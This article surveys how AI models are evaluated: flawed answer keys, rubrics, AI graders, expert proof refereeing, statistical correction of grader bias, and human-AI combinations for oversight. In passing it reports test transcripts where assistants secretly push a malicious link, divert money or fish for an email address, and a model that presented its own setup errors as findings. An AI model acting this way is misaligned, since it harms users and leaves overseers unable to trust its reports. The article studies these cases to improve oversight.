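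Wrong answer keys make it hard to tell how good the best model is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined problems and answers from six benchmarks. They attributed most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong to faults in the question, the key or the grading. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise may come from dropping questions rather than correcting keys, because the experts excluded some questions that they did not repair. Still, a model that seemed to struggle with advanced physics now seems to be nearing the benchmark's maximum score.

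Auditors have a practical reason to neglect undisputed questions. If about 158 of the 5,406 MMLU questions have wrong keys and all twelve models disputed 63 of those keys, about 95 wrong keys remain among the 5,337 questions that were not unanimously disputed. An expert would have to check about 56 of those questions to find one error, whereas nearly every unanimously disputed question contains one. Questions on which only some models disagree are an intermediate option. In the medical study, the auditor found faults in 61% of the questions that all twelve models missed and 13% of those on which the four leading models disagreed. Experts could check the unanimously missed questions first, then those with partial disagreement, and keep some time for a random sample of the rest.

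## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics and AI graders

Medical advice, a proof or a research plan can be good in many ways, so evaluators cannot grade it against a short answer key. Usually, experts write a rubric or another standard for a good answer, an AI grader applies it to thousands of answers, and people regrade a sample to find out how far to trust the AI grader.

### What the experts write

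HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in thousands of medical conversations this way. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how each criterion in the benchmark's rubrics is worth positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can reproduce research papers, also uses structured criteria.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A rubric in this style might look like this:

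| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby to a doctor right away | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs, such as refusing to feed | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature reliably | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Gives a dose and suggests waiting until morning | −8 | Not met | Met |
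| Total | | 12 | 2 |

The score is the total divided by the 20 positive points available, so Answer A gets 60% and Answer B gets 10%. Without the negative criterion, Answer B would get 50% for advice that could be dangerous. Grading mistakes also change the score more on criteria worth more points. If an AI grader overlooks the dose in Answer B, the answer's score rises by 40 percentage points, while a mistake about plain language changes it by only 10.

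*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, shows why people use AI graders. It graded 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, 12,218 of them about content to avoid, using a separate GPT-4.1 request for each criterion. A physician spending one minute per criterion would have needed nearly 700 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simpler standard for answers of 100 to 400 words. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend that experts describe correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. If graders can only mark answers right or wrong, a model that is one step short of the solution scores the same as one that knows nothing about the subject. Partial credit lets evaluators see earlier that models are getting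 close to correct answers.

The question and the grading instructions also have to match. If the instructions require two items out of a list of five, the question has to ask for two. The instructions should also leave out facts the question doesn't ask for. If a question asks for the name of the UK prime minister, for example, and the instructions also give the date of the election, an AI grader may deduct points from an answer that gives only the name. The institute typically has people or AI systems try the questions in two or three rounds and revises the questions and instructions each time. Answers that are difficult to grade are a sign that the instructions need work.

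The institute's sample prompt for an AI grader states that the instructions are exhaustive, tells the grader to accept synonyms, and forbids it to use outside information when marking an answer as correct. This restriction makes grades more consistent, but a model can lose points for a correct answer that the experts did not think of. This will happen more often as models come to know more than the people who write the instructions.

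Graders mark refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, it scores 60% on all questions and 75% on those it attempted. Evaluators can compare the two scores to see how much of the shortfall comes from unwillingness or lack of tools.

### Agreement with experts

Evaluators validate an AI grader by comparing its grades with those of experts, and the experts' grades with each other. HealthBench includes data for this. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that physicians graded 29,511 model responses against 34 criteria that recur across conversations, giving 60,896 grades, or about two per response.

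The usual measure on this data is macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met". This keeps a grader from scoring well by marking every criterion the same way. If 90 of 100 criteria are met and a grader marks all 100 as met, it agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47, the average of 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

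*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, compares AI graders with physicians, and physicians with each other, on 52 of the original English cases. The AI graders reached 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians reached 0.728 against each other. The AI graders therefore agreed with physicians somewhat less than a second physician did, but agreement between physicians was not very high either. On the Japanese cases, two physicians reached 0.756 against each other, and their total scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, nearly a quarter of full marks.

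Disagreement of that size makes the score for any single answer unreliable. But if it is mostly random, it largely cancels out in an average over thousands of answers. A grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts the average more, and this may not show up in macro-F1, because two graders with the same macro-F1 can err in opposite directions.

Later validations have found AI graders that are too strict and others that are too lenient. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned grader did for all 11 models compared. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, reports AI graders that inflated scores by an average of 0.18 to 0.36, with Llama 4 Maverick inflating them most. In *MedPsy* (2026), three AI graders differed consistently in how high they scored models on HealthBench but ranked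 the models in nearly the same order.

The UK institute therefore checks reliability and bias separately. For reliability it uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measure can give more weight to a disagreement between "correct" and "incorrect" than to one between "correct" and "partially correct". Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see values of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. For bias, they compare the share of answers marked correct by experts with the share marked correct by the AI grader.

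Improving the grader's prompt helped most, especially by adding examples of graded answers and an instruction to reason before grading. Taking the most common of five grades helped less. The institute also found that a grader that does well on a weaker model's answers may do badly on a stronger model's. For each new model that is much more capable or comes from a new family, experts typically grade 50 answers per question set, and the institute compares their grades with the AI grader's.

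### Two graders, two rankings

A stronger model can give correct answers in forms that a weak grader doesn't recognize. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, measured this effect on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. To create a revised set, Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician checked every problem statement, fixed what could be fixed, and tagged 247 problems that a grader could not fairly mark against a short key.

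Five models then answered the 4,181 untagged problems, and two AI graders compared their final answers with the key. One grader was Omni-Judge, Omni-MATH's small model trained for this task, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
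| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro came third with one grader and first with the other. The gap between its two scores was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points on the hardest. This may be partly because harder problems tend to have answers that can be written in more ways.

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its key was faulty. On the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and the model had answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number. Other cases were harder, including one where two mathematicians and a panel of five AI models had to work out that a long sum in the key always equals *n*(*n*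 + 1)/3, rounded up.

The 96.4% applies only to disagreements. Nobody checked the answers on which both graders agreed, so the audit cannot detect mistakes they shared. The figure is also much worse than GPT-5's total would suggest, since the two graders' scores for GPT-5 differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. With 338 disagreements, that means Omni-Judge was stricter on about 191 answers and more lenient on about 147. Most of its errors canceled out for GPT-5 but not for Gemini, so its comparison of the two models was misleading.

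A better grader does not fix a flawed question or answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The answer key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs. GPT-5 mini marked this wrong because its instructions were to trust the key, while Omni-Judge accepted it for bad reasons. In 28 of the tagged problems, the question referred to a missing picture and GPT-5 answered that it lacked the information to solve it. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 sensible replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

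Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing partial credit and abstentions, and using several graders on contested answers. Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. AI graders may also favor answers from related models.

### Work that experts still grade by hand

A grader can learn little from a final number about whether the argument behind it is sound. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes an AI grader that compared results on research problems with the published answers, and notes that these grades are "not proof reviews". First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, evaluates the proofs themselves, so people read them.

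Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the June 2026 round. Four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them, with two or three specialists on each solution. The organizers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Each solution got one of four grades:

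- Essentially flawless: any objections concern style.
- Minor revisions: a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: a flaw that takes significant work to repair.
- Reject: no clear way to save the strategy.

The first two count as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organizers told them to ask for minor revisions only if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error without anyone needing to check the correction.

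Even this did not settle every case. One solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, relied on a claim, stated as fact, that its citations did not support. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a long time looking for a proof themselves. After they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, the editors rejected it.

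A rubric based on the known solution would have been easier to apply. AI graders of olympiad proofs often work this way, and the prompts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) include a reference solution and marking guidelines. But one system solved a First Proof problem about random processes differently from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless, but it could have lost points under a rubric built from the human authors' steps for omitting steps it didn't need.

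Rubrics for proofs can also reward the wrong work. Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. Such a solution would earn many points under a rubric that rewards each correct step. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) addresses this in its 0-to-7 scale for olympiad proofs, which gives no points for restating the problem and at most two to a solution that establishes only routine steps.

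How serious a gap is depends partly on the purpose of the grading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives two sets of grading instructions. In the set for rigorous olympiad solutions, a missing argument is substantial if a competent reader could not readily supply it. In the set for expert-level proof sketches, the same gap can be minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. Two graders using different sets could therefore disagree about the same proof even if both followed their instructions correctly.

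Hand grading takes a lot of specialist time. Thirty referees working for two days comes to about a day and a half per solution. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organizers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Another organizer, Mohammed Abouzaid, says in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the round was how difficult the solutions were to check.

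For the October 2026 round, the organizers kept the human referees but changed the scoring. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the scale ran from −1 to 1. Wrong solutions could score below zero, while blank ones and admitted partial results scored zero for correctness. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Anthropic's Siege system declined to submit five of its ten solutions, which also left the referees with fewer to read. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine of the ten problems.

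The referees' reports can also be used to test AI graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned reports from the June round into a test with 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and 24 known errors. The test is small, but specialists have already done the difficult work of checking the proofs.

Epoch AI also grades by hand when it tests models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its staff hold the models to the standard they expect of an employee. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count 65% as a failed task because an editor would reject or revise such work from a person.

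One of their examples shows how a rubric's total score can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the models' word budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report can satisfy many rubric items on clarity, format and analysis and still be useless, because its main conclusion comes from a setup error. Adding up points works for faults that only lower an answer's quality, but a rubric also needs a rule that fails an answer outright if a fault makes it useless.

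Newer models were available by November 2026, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

### Correcting a biased grader from a small sample

Evaluators who can't grade every answer by hand can use a few expert grades to correct the average score an AI grader gives. The technique is called prediction-powered inference, and *AutoEval Done Right* applies it to evaluating models.

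Suppose an AI grader has scored 1,000 answers between 0 and 1. Call its score for one answer *f*, and the score an expert would give the same answer *y*. The evaluators want the average of *y* over all 1,000 answers. For every answer, *y* = *f* − (*f* − *y*), so the same is true of the averages:

average expert score = average AI score − average of (AI score − expert score).

The evaluators already know the average score the AI grader gave, say 0.70. The last term is the average amount by which the AI grader overscores answers, which they can estimate by having experts regrade 100 answers chosen at random. If the AI grader scored those 100 answers 0.08 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. This method is right on average however biased the AI grader is, because the regraded answers are a random sample.

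The evaluators could also ignore the AI grader and average the 100 expert scores. The corrected estimate is more precise than this average when the gaps between the two graders' scores vary less than the expert scores do. Suppose the expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the gaps have one of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.4/√100 = 0.04 with expert scores alone and 0.2/√100 = 0.02 with the correction. Without the AI grader, experts would have to grade about 400 answers to get the same precision as the corrected estimate. But if the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction's standard error is about 0.05, and the evaluators would do better to use the expert scores alone.

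The sample has to be random. If experts regrade mainly short answers because they are quick to read, and the AI grader inflates the scores of long answers most, the correction will be too small. The sample also has to cover each model separately if the evaluators want to compare models. Suppose two models both get 0.70 from a grader that scores one 0.02 too high and the other 0.14 too high. A shared correction of 0.08 puts both at 0.62, when their true scores are 0.68 and 0.56. The UK institute collects 50 expert grades for each new model, which guards against this error. With the same spread of gaps, 50 grades determine the correction to within about 0.055, which is enough to detect that a grader scores 0.08 too high but not to separate two models 0.03 apart.

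The expert grades also have to be right, because the method moves the AI grader's average towards the average the experts would have given. Random mistakes by the experts only widen the margin of error, but a flaw they consistently miss biases the estimate. If the AI grader misses the same flaw, its scores match the experts' and the method has no gap to correct. Suppose both accept 70% of a set of proofs, and a fifth of the accepted proofs contain an error that neither can see. The estimate is 70% when the true figure is 56%, and a larger sample narrows the margin of error without reducing this bias.

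One of the rejected First Proof solutions contained an error of this kind. It reached the right conclusion and was presented as a complete proof, but it used a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error. Three specialists caught it, but if the work were beyond even the best specialists, evaluators would have no expert grades like these to correct other grades against.

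## When a person and an AI together judge better than either alone

Evaluators who have both human raters and an AI grader can rely on one of them or combine their judgments. Combining them is worthwhile only if the result is more accurate than the better of the two alone, which researchers call complementarity.

Judging better than either the person or the AI alone is a stricter test than improving the person's judgment. Suppose a rater judges 60% of answers correctly, an AI judges 80% correctly, and the rater with the AI's help reaches 75%. The help added 15 points, but evaluators would still get more accurate verdicts from the AI alone. People working with a model passed the stricter test in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and contractors working with CriticGPT passed it by one measure. In several later experiments, people working with an AI failed it.

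### Routing and assistance

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe two ways to combine human and AI judgments. In routing, which they call hybridization, the AI and the raters work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict counts in each case. Their rule uses the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the remaining cases to the raters. In assistance, the rater sees some of the AI's work before giving the verdict.

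With routing, the gain over using the AI alone is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases).

People who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve the combined judgment, provided that the AI's confidence can be used to identify cases where they are more accurate.

Assistance can fail because raters trust the AI too much or too little. To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues take the cases the AI gets wrong and check whether raters do worse with its help than without it. To measure under-reliance, they take the cases the AI gets right and count how often raters still give the wrong verdict. The comparison with unaided raters matters because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, so a rater who repeats the AI's mistake might have made it anyway.

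### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested both approaches on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

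The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 40 runs remained and 24 rated the sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

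The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, whom nobody had selected for skill at checking facts. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is also below the AI.)

On 280 sentences, however, the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people adds

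280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points,

which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, in return for having several people judge each of 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes routing look somewhat better than it would on new ones. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

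### Evidence without verdicts

Next, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of crowd workers different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked without help. The table shows, for two of these forms of help, how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
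| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.) Raters who saw the verdicts benefited most when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the two effects nearly canceled out. Raters who saw only the evidence benefited less when the AI was right, but its errors did not make them less accurate.

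A likely reason is that the AI's searches were more reliable than its conclusions. A quotation from a good source stays useful even if the AI misreads it, and a rater who sees no verdict has to work out what the quotation implies. Routing makes this more important because it sends people the cases where the AI's conclusions are least reliable.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is well established in this experiment, but the advantage of showing evidence alone is less certain. Showing evidence alone was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and one such result in nine could be luck. Its lead over the full output was not statistically significant. Every form of help also made raters slower.

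Jain and colleagues then showed the evidence to 264 raters, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system to 91.3%. The evidence may not account for all of the improvement over 89.3%, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and had become better at the task.

Results from a later round suggest that practice matters. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unaided majority votes. Adding the evidence made no significant difference, perhaps because practiced raters found good sources themselves. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

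### A wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain also led a test of both approaches on much more varied material. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including logic puzzles, questions about long stories, graduate-level science and factual questions. Three of the sources contain transcripts of an AI assistant, and raters must decide whether it is behaving suspiciously. The study used GPT-5-mini as the AI and 420 Prolific workers as the human raters. The workers could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

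The researchers excluded one source that the AI had almost mastered. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose the routing thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results, which avoids the weakness in the fact-checking study. The AI was right on 68.9% of those 952 items, and a majority of raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small an effect.

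People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items. A perfect routing rule would have sent only those items to people and reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was not a reliable way to identify them. Xu and colleagues examined 122 test items that were among those the AI was least confident about for each source. The majority of raters was right on 35.2% of them and the AI on 37.7%, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy. By contrast, people in the fact-checking study did nearly 11 points better than the AI on the cases they received.

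On the suspicious-assistant transcripts, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher confidence only about half the time, so rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix the problem. On one of the three sources, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident.

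A better routing rule might depend on the type of question. Xu and colleagues noticed that the factual searches where people beat the AI needed only a single lookup, while the AI was better at chaining several facts together. In one set of transcripts, people caught an assistant steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, and the AI caught suspicious links. These patterns are plausible, but they rest on few cases, and nobody has tested a routing rule based on them.

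### Two suggestions, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on the 122 low-confidence items. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Raters improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, 61% of raters adopted one of its suggestions.

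Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the fact-checking study's definition, because raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had alone. Complementarity requires people to correct the AI on these items, and the result shows that the help rarely enabled them to do so. Raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

The other form of assistance was subtask delegation, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. The rater helped with those on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. The table gives the number of correct answers, using majority votes for the people and the delegation results.

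| Source | Items | People alone | AI alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic and other puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Suspicious assistants | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation worked well for questions that break into separate lookups, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On the long stories, the AI asked people for almost no help, so its success there is little evidence of teamwork. On GPQA Diamond, the AI sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every subtask, and the procedure did not catch the mistake.

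The failure on suspicious assistants has a different cause. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a malicious link in a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing yes or no would have got about half of the 17 transcripts right, so the procedure was evidently not addressing the question. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, which might well help, but they have not tested it.

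They also suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because raters do not see the AI's answers. However, they describe an interface that shows those answers, so the experiment cannot support that explanation.

### Knowing that the AI is usually right

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone, even if the person judges none of the AI's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the others, they score 40% + 0.65 × 60% = 79%.

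Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that something like this explains part of Bowman and colleagues' result. They reanalyzed the data and found that participants who had longer conversations with the model about MMLU questions were less likely to answer correctly. This strategy loses its advantage once the model has all the knowledge the person has.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with questions on topics their participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

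In the first experiment, 192 Prolific workers each answered four questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and then revised their answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but participants would have done better by copying the AI. Those who read both arguments reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. The arguments helped mainly on questions that the AI got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

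The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group improved on GPT-4's own 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

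After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A participant who verifies three true statements in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion. The questions may also be part of the cause, since a layperson who researches a difficult point of law can find misleading material without help from an AI.

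Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them, at 87.5% and 89.6%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the AI's answers may have lowered the best researchers' scores as well as raising the worst researchers' scores.

### The average of many experiments

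*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions and improve results on creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

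Evaluating a strong model is a decision task on which the AI grader may already be more accurate than the rater, so both patterns are discouraging. But most of the experiments predate today's models, and the average effect was close to zero in those from 2022 and 2023. An average is also a poor guide to how well the best available design performs. In the fact-checking study, most forms of help made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but routing and quoted evidence together beat the AI by more than three points.

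### Would better interfaces, training or experts help?

Poor interfaces may partly explain these results, since the same AI in the fact-checking study helped or harmed raters depending on what they saw. But some sensible changes have achieved little. Earlier research suggests that people rely less blindly on an AI if they must commit to an answer before seeing its advice. Recchia and colleagues' participants always did so and still failed to beat the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus for accurate work that doubled their pay, but it did not reduce over-reliance.

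Some evidence suggests that training helps. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and notes that most gave participants little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. The combinations tended to do better when participants found out whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with a gain when people received this feedback and with a loss when they did not. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Such feedback also requires an answer key, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

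The case for experts is stronger, because most people in these experiments were not experts. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used crowd workers, as did the first confirmation-bias experiment. The second confirmation-bias experiment used freelancers. A crowd worker can contribute little to a question about organic chemistry. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might change the results considerably on GPQA Diamond and *Humanity's Last Exam*.

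The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than groups of only professionals or only AI systems, because people and AI made different errors. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 70% if they all make the same errors. Experts who disagree with each other, as HealthBench's physicians often did, can therefore still be valuable in a group.

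This is good evidence for using experts where they are available, and for collecting their judgments before they see the AI's. It does not show that experts can correct an AI that knows much more than they do. For that, the experts would need to be right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong, and evaluators would need a way to recognize those cases or give the experts' votes enough weight.

People may keep an advantage on questions about what people want. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate on cases defined by human values, and that an AI cannot work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. A commenter on their post objected that people contradict themselves, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Even then, evaluators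 would have to convene the committee sometimes to check the predictions.

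## When the assistant shares the tested model's mistakes

Medical professionals and AI systems made better diagnoses together because their errors differed. An evaluator who uses one AI system to check another cannot assume that their errors will differ, and a checker with the same gaps as the tested model will miss the mistakes those gaps cause.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of answers. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of what the first one missed, so 1% of the faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both, and the second checker finds no faults that the first one missed.

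Most pairs lie somewhere in between. Let each checker miss a share *p* of the faults. The share that both miss is *p*² if they are independent and *p* if they overlap completely, a difference of *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *ρ* between their misses measures how much of this difference the pair has covered, from 0 for independence to 1 for complete overlap. Both therefore miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

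With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but the correlated one catches only 45.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three checkers each miss two of the same four faults. If the first misses faults 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, then all three miss fault 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, at least one checker catches each fault. The correlation between any two checkers is zero in both cases.

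### How alike models' mistakes are

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity without this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

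Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Independent models score 0. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers how confident the models are.)

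Goel and colleagues computed this score for 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern among over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This agreement was only about two percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, but it rose by more than five points with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

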